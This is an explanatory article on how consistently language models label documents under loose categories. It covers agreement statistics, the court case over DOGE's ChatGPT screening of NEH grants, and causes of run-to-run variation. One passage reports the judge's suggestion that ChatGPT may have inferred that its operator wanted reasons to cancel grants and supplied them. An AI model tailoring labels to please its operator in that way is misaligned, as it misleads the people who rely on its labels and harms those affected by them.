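# How consistently language models label documents under vague, contested or changing definitions

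## Loose categories and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort documents into categories by following a written instruction. Researchers use them to code news stories, tweets and party manifestos, and a 2026 US court case concerned humanities grants that ChatGPT had screened for a link to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Earlier automated methods needed a keyword list or hand-labelled examples. A language model needs only the name of the category, so its operator can label ten thousand documents without deciding what the category covers. Most people have a rough idea of what "harassment", "deceptive" and "related to DEI" mean, but none of these categories has a single definition. Researchers who study how consistent such labels are take most of their tools from the older study of human readers who label texts by hand.

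### What happens in a classification sweep

A classification sweep is one pass in which a model labels every document in a collection under the same category. For each document, a program sends the model a prompt and the text, then turns the model's reply into a label, sometimes keeping a short reason with it. Flagging a document means labeling it as belonging to the category, and the flag rate is the share of documents flagged.

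Halterman and Keith (2024) give a typical exchange in *Codebook LLMs*. Their prompt told the model to act as an expert political scientist, defined twelve kinds of violent event in Pakistan, and ended with a news story about schoolboys whose demonstration for a detained student led to scuffles and gunfire at a barricade. Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download, returned the label for a violent political demonstration and a few lines of explanation. The program kept only the label.

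*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) explains that a model produces a label as it does any other text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text generated so far. In the Pakistani example, the model wrote its explanation after the label, so the explanation had no part in producing the label and should not be taken as the model's reasons for it.

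A label definition is the text that tells a labeller what belongs in a category. It may be a single word. A codebook is a full written set of label definitions, with inclusion rules, exclusions and examples. One that Halterman and Keith used for party manifestos has 142 categories and runs to almost 4,000 words. The sweep's configuration is the model, its version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for turning replies into labels. Small choices in the configuration can change which label a document gets. For example, Halterman and Keith suspect that a model would label a drone strike as an assassination if the prompt gave only the definition of "assassination" and asked for a yes-or-no answer, because nothing in the prompt shows that the codebook has a separate category for drone strikes.

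### Vague, contested and shifting categories

A category can be loose in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

A category is vague when some cases fall on its boundary. A man of two metres is clearly tall and a man of 1.5 metres clearly isn't, but people hesitate at 1.8 metres, even when they mean exactly the same thing by "tall". In a sweep, the borderline cases are documents that competent readers of the same definition could reasonably place on either side.

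A category is contested when people hold rival definitions of it. Someone who thinks a sport needs physical exertion will confidently exclude chess, while someone who thinks it needs only organised competition will just as confidently include it. Research projects also differ in their definitions. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest, while CAMEO, a standard scheme for coding political events, excludes such rallies. Philosophers have theories about why disputes over the definitions of some concepts, such as democracy, never end.

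A shifting category has a definition that changes over time. Pluto was classed as a planet until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded it. If two people sort the same list of celestial bodies, one using a 1995 textbook and the other a 2015 one, they will disagree about Pluto even though both followed their textbooks correctly.

"Harassment" is vague, contested and changing. A single awkward remark about a colleague's clothes may be borderline under any definition, people disagree about whether the speaker's intention matters, and employers and legislators rewrite their definitions every few years. A longer definition can leave fewer borderline cases, but somebody still has to choose between rival definitions, and the chosen one can be out of date a year later.

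### From a general idea to a rule

Political scientists faced this problem long before language models existed, since "democracy" is no easier to define than "harassment". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels between an idea and its labels. The first is the background concept, which covers all the meanings that people attach to a word. The second is the systematized concept, the one formulation that a particular researcher adopts, usually as an explicit definition. The third is the indicators, the procedure that assigns scores or labels, and the fourth is the scores themselves. The first two levels hardly differ for "triangle", but a researcher studying "democracy" has to choose among several meanings. That choice is limited, because a researcher who goes outside the accepted range of meanings will be misunderstood. Adcock and Collier also warn researchers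 against claiming that the word itself rules out everyone else's choice.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) work through an example close to the cases that sweeps deal with, text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then take a definition from the literature, text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or that threatens people's sense of security or dignity, and find it still too broad to apply. So they identify patterns that a reader can spot in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They consider the labelling only after this, including who the labellers should be, what guidelines and counterexamples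 they need, and a pilot round to find ambiguities.

This separation is useful when someone objects to a result. Wallach and colleagues imagine a coworker who notices that the list of patterns omits common slurs. That complaint is about the systematized concept, so more careful labelling would not resolve it. A complaint that labellers overlooked an animal comparison in a document is about the labelling, and rereading the document can settle it. An employee who protests that "this email isn't harassment" might be objecting to either the concept or the labelling.

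When the prompt contains only a word, the middle level is missing, and the labels reflect, at best, the background concept as the model absorbed it from its training text. In the rally example above, a model given only the word "protest" will give each rally the same label for both projects, and that label will be wrong for one of the projects.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if repeated labelling gives the same answer, and valid if they measure what the operator meant to measure. For Adcock and Collier, validity means that the labels capture the systematized concept. Unreliability produces random error, while invalidity produces error that leans consistently in one direction.

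Labeling documents consistently can conflict with capturing the intended concept. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, give the example of keyword counting, which is perfectly repeatable but usually misses some of the concept. A program that flags every document containing the word "equity" will return the same labels on every run, but it will also flag reports on home equity and private equity. Relying more on readers' judgment captures the concept better but allows readers to disagree.

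Methodologists disagree about how reliability and validity relate. Some hold that unreliable labels can still be valid in the sense of being right on average, while others hold that labels must be reliable to be valid. Adcock and Collier report both views without choosing between them. Barrie and colleagues take the second view, treating stability as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* rejects the underlying assumption that each text has one correct label, and argues that some disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the text. This objection has force for loose categories. When two readers disagree about a borderline document, their disagreement shows the operator that the document is ambiguous, and training them until they agree would hide this. The objection is weaker when readers disagree about documents that the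 definition plainly covers.

A reliability check on human labellers may compare one person's labels on two occasions, or the labels of different people. Barrie and colleagues apply both comparisons to models by treating each repeated run or rewording of a prompt as a separate labeller. The same formulas can therefore measure agreement between two people, between two models, or among thirty runs of one model.

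### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two labellers, A and B, go through 1,000 documents under the same label definition, with these results:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| A does not flag | 20 | 955 | 975 |
| Total | 25 | 975 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of documents that get the same label from both:

p_o = (5 + 955) / 1,000 = 0.96

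The 96% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all of it comes from documents that neither labeller flagged. Two people who flag very few documents will agree on most of them, however they choose which ones to flag. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes from the University of York, gives an extreme example in which one observer answers "yes" for 20 subjects in 100, another answers "no" every time without looking, and the two agree on 80% of subjects.

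Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The commonest measure of it is Cohen's kappa. If A and B scattered their 25 flags over the collection independently of each other, the share of documents on which they would still agree is the chance of a joint flag plus the chance of a joint non-flag:

p_e = (0.025 × 0.025) + (0.975 × 0.975) = 0.951

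Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, as a fraction of the most that anyone could achieve above it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here chance alone would produce about 95% agreement, and the labellers' 96% is less than a fifth of the way from there to 100%.

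Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the documents. With two labellers and a yes-or-no label it reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × o / (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the number of labels (two per document, so 2,000), o is the number of documents on which the two labellers differ (40), and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "no" and "yes" labels from both labellers combined (1,950 and 50). The result is 1 − (1,999 × 40) / (1,950 × 50), again about 0.18.

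Kappa and alpha differ when one labeller flags much more than the other. Suppose two labellers disagree on 400 of 1,000 documents, and "yes" makes up half of all labels. If each labeller flagged 200 of the disputed documents, kappa and alpha are both 0.20. If the same labeller flagged all 400, alpha stays at 0.20 and kappa rises to 0.31, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each labeller's own flag rate, while alpha pools the two rates. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, count this against kappa, since a consistent lean in one labeller is a form of unreliability. They are recommending Krippendorff's own measure, but the arithmetic supports their criticism, and alpha also handles any number of labellers, missing labels and graded scales.

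### Rare and very common labels

Both measures depend heavily on how often labellers use the label. The same raw agreement of 96% gives very different kappas as the flag rate changes:

| Share that each labeller flags | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 96% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95.1% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.92 |
| 91% | 83.6% | 0.76 |
| 97.5% | 95.1% | 0.18 |

As in the third row, flagging too many documents inflates raw agreement just as flagging very few does. Two labellers who each flag 91% of a collection independently and at random will agree on about 84% of it (0.91² + 0.09²), so 84% agreement at those rates is no better than chance.

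Published studies show the same pattern. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of posts about the harm done by the QAnon conspiracy movement, a GPT-based labeller and a human rater agreed on whether sadness was present in 90 of 100 sampled posts. Sadness was present in 96% of the posts, so chance agreement was about 86.5% and kappa was only 0.26. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because almost everything they judged was "correct". *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly zero wherever one annotator, like the York observer, gave every item the same label.

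*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, using two examiners' verdicts, based on the left eye, on whether 60 dogs were fit to breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, 52 of them fit and one unfit, so raw agreement was 88%, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 fit and 26 unfit and left the seven disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77.

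Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, where prevalence is the true share of cases that belong to the category. Researchers who encounter it tend to call kappa "deflated" and offer a higher figure. One popular choice is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. For the 1,000 documents above it is 0.92, which is the 96% raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information.

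For someone who intends to act on the flags, the low kappa is a much better warning than the high raw agreement. The York notes derive what happens when two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate on every kind of document, which the notes call a very strong assumption. If each is right 98% of the time, raw agreement is 96% whatever the collection contains. Kappa is 0.92 when half the documents belong to the category and about 0.32 when one in a hundred does. At five in a thousand it falls to roughly 0.18, and the expected counts are almost exactly those in the table for A and B. About four in five of each labeller's flags would then be wrong, even though each labels 98% of all documents correctly.

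Still, kappa compresses too much into one number. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label. For flags, this is twice the number of joint flags divided by the two labellers' total flags, which gives 10 / 50, or 20%, for A and B. For non-flags it is 98%. Those two figures, or the four counts, show which label has low agreement. They also show how little evidence there is for a rare label. If A and B had shared seven flags instead of five, at the same flag rate, kappa would have been 0.26; with three it would have been 0.10.

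Kappas from collections with different prevalence are therefore not comparable, and a test sample with extra flagged documents will give a higher kappa than the collection it came from. Fixed pass marks have the same weakness. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts require 0.80. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a reference point for alpha but say it is not a pass-or-fail rule. Kowalska and colleagues call such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", and their own score of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on two others.

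### Agreement and correctness

No agreement figure, corrected or not, can show that the labels are right. In the table for A and B, if the operator's definition covers exactly the five documents that both labellers flagged, each of them flagged 20 documents wrongly. If it covers all 45 documents that either one flagged, every flag was correct but each labeller missed 20 documents. The table's counts are the same in both cases, so raw agreement, kappa and alpha are too.

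High agreement can also mislead. If two labellers both flag every document containing the word "equity", they reach a kappa of 1, but both wrongly flag every document about home equity loans. Barrie and colleagues give the same warning about their own stability score, which they propose as a check to run before testing accuracy.

Testing a model's accuracy requires something outside the sweep to check it against, normally labels that humans assigned under a stated definition. Nakamura and colleagues list three explanations for a mismatch between a model and a human reader: the model is wrong, the human is wrong, or the text and the rule together allow more than one defensible reading. Comparing the two labels does not show which explanation is correct. When they had 13 models and three human coders label texts from 14 political science studies, the models disagreed most on the texts that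 also divided the humans. This suggests that the third explanation is common, but a pattern across many texts cannot explain a particular mismatch. Somebody has to check each disputed document against the definition, and if the document is borderline, the definition may not determine which label is right.

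## The review of US humanities grants with ChatGPT

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museum work and public programmes. The grants were worth over $100 million. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body President Trump had created that January, chose which grants to cancel. One of them had used ChatGPT to label grants as related or unrelated to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

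Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued, and their lawyers obtained the prompt, the spreadsheets, and sworn testimony from the people involved. The judge used this material to reconstruct the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026).

### Staff ratings, a keyword list and a prompt

An executive order of January 2025 required agencies to end DEI and "environmental justice" grants as far as the law allowed, and another required them to stop funding "gender ideology". NEH staff began the review by rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable (N/A) for its connection to these subjects, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

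The two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in grant administration or reviewed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for a list of keywords, labelled "Detection Codes" in the spreadsheet, which the plaintiffs call the "Detection List". The list included "Tribal", "Equality", "Citizenship", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". Fox sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later testified that these labels were subjective. One of the "Craziest Grants" would have let people explore two national monuments and parks in the Southwest in virtual reality, guided by Native American voices.

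The day after the meeting, the NEH sent over its staff's ratings. Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had rated N/A, and submitted their descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard prompt. It began with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and continued with "Respond factually in less than 120 characters." ChatGPT had to start its reply with "Yes." or "No." and then explain briefly. The prompt ended with an instruction to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". McMahon leaves out this instruction, but the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026) includes it in its list of the plaintiffs' exhibits.

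ChatGPT received only the short description in the NEH's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that the two men did not look at grant applications or project websites either, and considered the descriptions thorough. Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The prompt therefore did not specify whether DEI covered hiring programmes, research about minorities, or any project meant to reach a wide audience.

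Fox's prompt was also broader than the executive order. The order directed agencies to identify grantees paid to "provide or advance" DEI, and NEH staff rated grants on how far they promoted it. Fox asked whether a description related to DEI "at all", so even a weak connection would count. A history of a racist massacre is related to DEI on most readings, but a historian can write one without running or advancing a DEI programme.

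### From answers to cancellation lists

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets with columns for "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". These went into a combined list with the grants that NEH staff had rated. According to ACLS, Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI, so grants rated "low" got the same "Yes" as grants rated "high".

In effect, a grant counted as DEI if either the NEH staff or ChatGPT had flagged it. Under this procedure, ChatGPT could catch grants the staff had missed, but neither could correct the other's false alarms.

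A human check could still have removed grants from the termination list. The NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, received the list without learning that ChatGPT had written the explanations in it. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that funding should continue where an explanation made clear that a project had no DEI component, but he conceded in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent most of the termination notices on 2 April, under McDonald's name.

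A "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection either. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep, so a wrong "Yes" could get a grant cancelled.

### The numbers

Accounts of the case use several figures that count different things:

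| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | Grants on the "Biden Grants" list that Cavanaugh sent to the NEH on 12 March |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE terminated as related to DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's lists "to cancel" |
| About 40 | Grants from the Biden years that DOGE spared |

Some sources give 1,163 descriptions instead of 1,162, probably because the last spreadsheet entry is in row 1163. The entries start in row 2, so there are 1,162. ACLS also gives 1,162.

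The often-quoted figure of 97% matches the share of grants that DOGE cancelled (1,477 of roughly 1,517, or 97.4%), not the share that ChatGPT flagged. About 420 of the cancelled grants had no DEI mark, and McMahon put their holders in a separate subclass of plaintiffs.

Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives a plausible estimate of 91% for ChatGPT's flag rate, but McMahon does not separately count the "Yes" answers. The 1,057 may include grants whose DEI mark came from NEH staff, which would make the estimate too high. It also leaves out any grants that ChatGPT flagged and DOGE then spared, which would make the estimate too low. Counting the answers in the published spreadsheet would give the actual rate.

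The staff ratings are of limited use for checking ChatGPT's answers. Staff had considered environmental justice and gender ideology as well as DEI, so an N/A meant that they saw no connection to any of the three. If ChatGPT was given only N/A grants, as McMahon's account implies, every "Yes" contradicted a staff rating. But kappa between the staff and ChatGPT would be zero whatever ChatGPT answered, because the staff ratings were all the same. A useful comparison would also need ChatGPT's answers for the grants that staff rated low, medium or high.

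### What ChatGPT flagged, and by whose definition

Some of the flags are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. ChatGPT flagged a Boston Symphony Orchestra grant to digitise fragile tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979, explaining that preserving the recordings "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion by sharing valuable cultural heritage". It flagged an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also gave a "Yes" and the tag "#DEI" to a study of how the plastics industry pushed American cities to rewrite their building codes, without mentioning any social group in its explanation.

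In other cases, the wording of the description may have been enough for ChatGPT to connect a grant to DEI. A whaling museum wanted to build an "inclusive" exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton, and ChatGPT's explanation repeated that word. Grant applicants routinely use such language, and a model asked for any connection to DEI can usually find one. In its March statement on the case, ACLS (2026) adds that DOGE flagged grants for improving heating and air-conditioning systems, training in preservation, and caring for collections after a natural disaster. NEH leaders conceded that these had no connection to DEI.

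ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, explaining that the film concerned an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox and McDonald both knew what the film was about but disagreed about the label. Fox testified that it was right because the film was "focused on a singular race", while McDonald thought it was wrong.

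Fox, McDonald and McMahon used different definitions. Fox counted a project as concerning a minority if it was "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". McDonald associated DEI with spending grant money to advance a particular social or political point of view. McMahon treats DEI itself as the viewpoint that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, citing an appeals court and two dictionaries. The Colfax film fits Fox's definition but not McDonald's, and the plastics study fits none of the three.

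Fox's definition is also broad enough to cover some of the flags that McMahon found absurd. One grant would have restored the oldest surviving Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, and ChatGPT flagged it as celebrating the "architecture and culture" of the period. McMahon objects that Dutch settlers were never a marginalised group. That is a good objection under McMahon's definition, but Fox's wording, "any ethnicity, culture, gender", does not require a group to be marginalised. Without a written definition, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT was wrong about the Albany house or applied a rule that Fox would have accepted.

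McMahon also compares two projects about veterans. ChatGPT flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, and its explanation was that the series would recognise their contributions. It did not flag a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, and its explanation was that the programme focused on veterans. McMahon concludes that ethnicity made the difference. This is quite likely, but the first project also set out to honour a group, while the second was closer to a reading club. A cleaner test would submit two versions of one description, changing only the words "Chinese American".

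McMahon found it clear from the explanations that, in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT said "Yes" solely because a project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. This finding has a similar difficulty, because the prompt required the label before the explanation, as in the Pakistani example. Unless the model did hidden reasoning before replying, the explanation is weak evidence of what produced the label. The legal conclusion does not depend on what produced the labels, since Fox adopted the explanations and defended several of them under oath.

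### The ruling of 7 May 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had singled out grants for the viewpoint it thought they expressed and for their association with the previous administration. She also found that they violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to select grants, and that DOGE had no legal authority to terminate NEH grants.

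The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the relevant context in the grant descriptions and "inform DEI rationale", and Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this argument. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon compared the government to a lawyer who files a brief with invented citations and blames the chatbot, and held that once officials adopt such labels in an official action, the labels are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

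The missing definition mattered less to the outcome than the reason for the cancellations. McMahon noted the lack of a definition repeatedly and called many of the labels incoherent. But when the government argued that the court would have to examine whether each grant really was DEI, McMahon answered that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct". The constitutional violation was cancelling grants for their perceived viewpoint, which DOGE would have done even with accurate labels. A careful codebook might have saved the grant for the Boston Pops tapes, but cancelling the Colfax film's grant would still have been unlawful.

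The part about responsibility is probably more useful to operators of other sweeps. The people who choose the criterion and act on the labels are responsible for them, including the labels they never read. McMahon did not object to the use of a language model as such, and the reasoning would apply equally to a keyword list or a hired reader.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds. The order did not require immediate payment. The case has since gone to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. According to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, the court is still considering whether the terminations violated equal protection.

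### Two other government screenings

Federal agencies also used keywords to screen grants held by University of California researchers, who sued in *Thakur v. Trump*. McMahon quotes the appeals court as noting that the government did not dispute that it ended the grants because they promoted DEI or environmental justice. A keyword search is cruder than a language model, but anyone who has the keywords and the descriptions can see exactly which word caused each match, which isn't possible with ChatGPT's "Yes" to the whaling museum.

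In 2025 ProPublica described a tool that a DOGE engineer had built for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A language model read the agency's contracts and marked those the agency could supposedly do without as "munchable". Its prompt gave more guidance than Fox's. For example, contracts for direct patient care were to be kept, while those several steps removed from it were munchable. But the model still had to decide how many steps separate a maintenance contract from a patient. The tool also got contract values wrong, which a better definition of "munchable" would not have fixed. It read only the opening part of each contract, and it valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

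### One answer per grant

The NEH material is unusually detailed about what happened to the labels, but it cannot show how consistent they were because it contains only one ChatGPT answer for each description. Estimating how often a label flips would require repeated answers to the same prompt, and estimating the effect of wording would require answers to different prompts. The examples that McMahon discusses cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because the lawyers and the judge chose them to make a point. An audit could start by checking a random sample of the 1,162 answers against a stated definition.

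McMahon does not say which version of ChatGPT Fox used, or whether each description went into a new conversation. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This would have been possible only if earlier requests were still available to ChatGPT when it answered later ones. In that case, a grant's label might also have depended on which grants came before it.

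Some of the published answers also break the rules in the published prompt. The prompt banned the words "This description" and set a limit of 120 characters, but the explanation for the plastics study begins "This description highlights" and runs to more than 170. The explanation for the West Texas programme begins "This initiative", which the prompt also banned. ChatGPT may not have followed its instructions, or Fox may have added the ban partway through after seeing the same phrases repeatedly, in which case the 1,162 descriptions did not all get the same prompt. Rerunning the published prompt today might therefore not reproduce the original results. If the whaling museum got a "No", the cause could be the prompt, a newer model or ordinary variation between runs.

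## Why the same model labels the same document differently on different runs

An operator can send the same document and prompt to a model twice and get "Yes" the first time and "No" the second. Part of the cause is deliberate randomness in how models write text. Some variation remains after the operator turns that randomness off, and it can grow more in models that reason before answering.

### Sampling and temperature

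The model computes a score for each possible next token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1 for the whaling museum's grant, about one run in ten will return "No", even though the prompt and the description are the same every time.

The temperature setting controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. The software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which for two tokens raises the odds to the power of 1/temperature. At a temperature of 1, the odds for the museum stay at 9 to 1 in favor of "Yes". At 0.5 they become 81 to 1, and the probability of "No" falls from 10% to about 1%. The same change in temperature has much less effect when the two probabilities are close. If "Yes" has a probability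 of 55% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to only 60%.

At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, however small its lead. This makes labels more repeatable, but it also means an operator can't find close calls by repeating the run. A document with a 55% chance of "Yes" at temperature 1 gets "Yes" on nearly every run at temperature zero, just like one with a 99% chance.

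### What still varies at temperature zero

In theory, a model at temperature zero returns the same text every time. Commercial services often don't, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

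*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation between runs to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the software splits up the additions, and so their order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the operator can neither see nor control. The article also shows that a common explanation, that graphics processors (GPUs) finish parallel additions in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets exactly the same result each time.

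To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

A one-word label should vary much less between runs than a long text does. Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change a label only when "Yes" and "No" have almost equal scores. A long text has many points where two tokens might nearly tie, while a label at the start of a reply has only one. With a prompt like Fox's, the explanation could change from run to run while the label stayed the same.

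The variation is avoidable. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change also made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version. Only someone who runs the model can make this change, so customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to make it.

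Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that the type and number of GPUs can also change a model's output at temperature zero, and that calculating with more digits reduces the problem. Someone who repeats a labelling run on different machines may therefore get a few different labels, even with the same model and settings.

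### Reasoning before the label

Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they give a label, and each token influences the ones that follow. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning models are especially sensitive to rounding, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. For example, a model might start from the word "inclusive" in the whaling museum's description and answer "Yes" in one run, but start from the whale skeleton and answer "No" in another.

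Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, provide some evidence of how much this affects labels. They asked eight models whether they would recommend a biomedical article, based only on its abstract. To check repeatability, they ran four versions of the prompt ten times each on 100 abstracts, with the temperature at zero, and measured agreement among the ten runs with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two labellers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the prompt. DeepSeek V3.1, which they classed as a general-purpose model, scored between 0.82 and 0.90.

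The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The pattern also did not hold consistently on a second task, in which the models rated recommended articles as good, very good or exceptional. V3.1 had a lower kappa than R1 with two of the four prompts. With one of those two, V3.1 gave nearly every article the top rating, which by itself lowers kappa.

Lower repeatability alone is not a reason to avoid reasoning models. On the recommendation task, GPT-5, a reasoning model, labeled documents less consistently across runs than Llama 3.3, but its labels matched the experts' more often, whichever prompt Wu and colleagues used.

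### The flip rate and borderline documents

The flip rate of a document is the share of repeated runs that depart from its most common label:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common label) / (all runs)

If 45 of 50 runs return "Yes", the flip rate is 10%. With two possible labels it can't exceed 50%.

Two runs disagree with each other more often than a single run gives the less common label, because either of the two may give it. If each run flags a document with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that two runs disagree is 2p(1 − p). For a document flagged with probability 0.9, a single run has a 10% chance of not flagging it, but two runs have a 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, chance of disagreeing.

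| Chance of "Yes" in one run | Expected flip rate over many runs | Pairs of runs that conflict | "Yes" by majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 0.70 | 30% | 42% | 84% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 49.5% | 59% |

Most of the variation in a sweep comes from documents near the model's own dividing line between "Yes" and "No". Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents have a flip rate of 1% and the other 100 have a flip rate of 40%. In one run, 49 labels are expected to differ from the document's majority label, and 40 of those belong to the 100 uncertain documents. The average flip rate is 4.9%, which is a poor guide to how often a particular document's label will flip.

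The documents a model labels inconsistently may not be the ones the definition leaves unclear. A model may give the same label on every run to a document that competent readers would find borderline, and give different labels to one that the definition plainly covers. A label that changes often between runs is a good reason to read the document, but it doesn't prove that the definition is unclear.

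### What repeated runs have found

The highest flip rates in this literature come from Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), in which two small OpenAI models chose the better answer in each of 29 pairs of answers to questions. Yagubyan made the task difficult on purpose by choosing pairs of similarly high quality. Each model judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1, and the mean flip rate was 13.6%. At temperature zero, with ten runs per pair, the rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

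As expected, the flips were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. The median flip rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model, eight of the 29 comparisons had rates above 20%. Yagubyan also reports a mean flip rate of 2.9% for "easy" comparisons and 23.6% for "hard" ones. However, the study defined easy and hard by the flip rate itself, so that gap can't show that difficulty caused the flips.

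These figures are a poor guide to document sweeps because they concern preferences between two nearly equal answers, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers from run to run. One of the models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the shuffling probably caused some of the flips. It could also explain some of the flips that remained at temperature zero, which Yagubyan attributes to rounding and batching.

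Studies of document labels have found much more consistent results, even for loose categories. Wu and colleagues found a mean kappa among ten runs of 0.885 on the recommendation task and 0.760 on the three-level rating, across all the models and prompts they tested.

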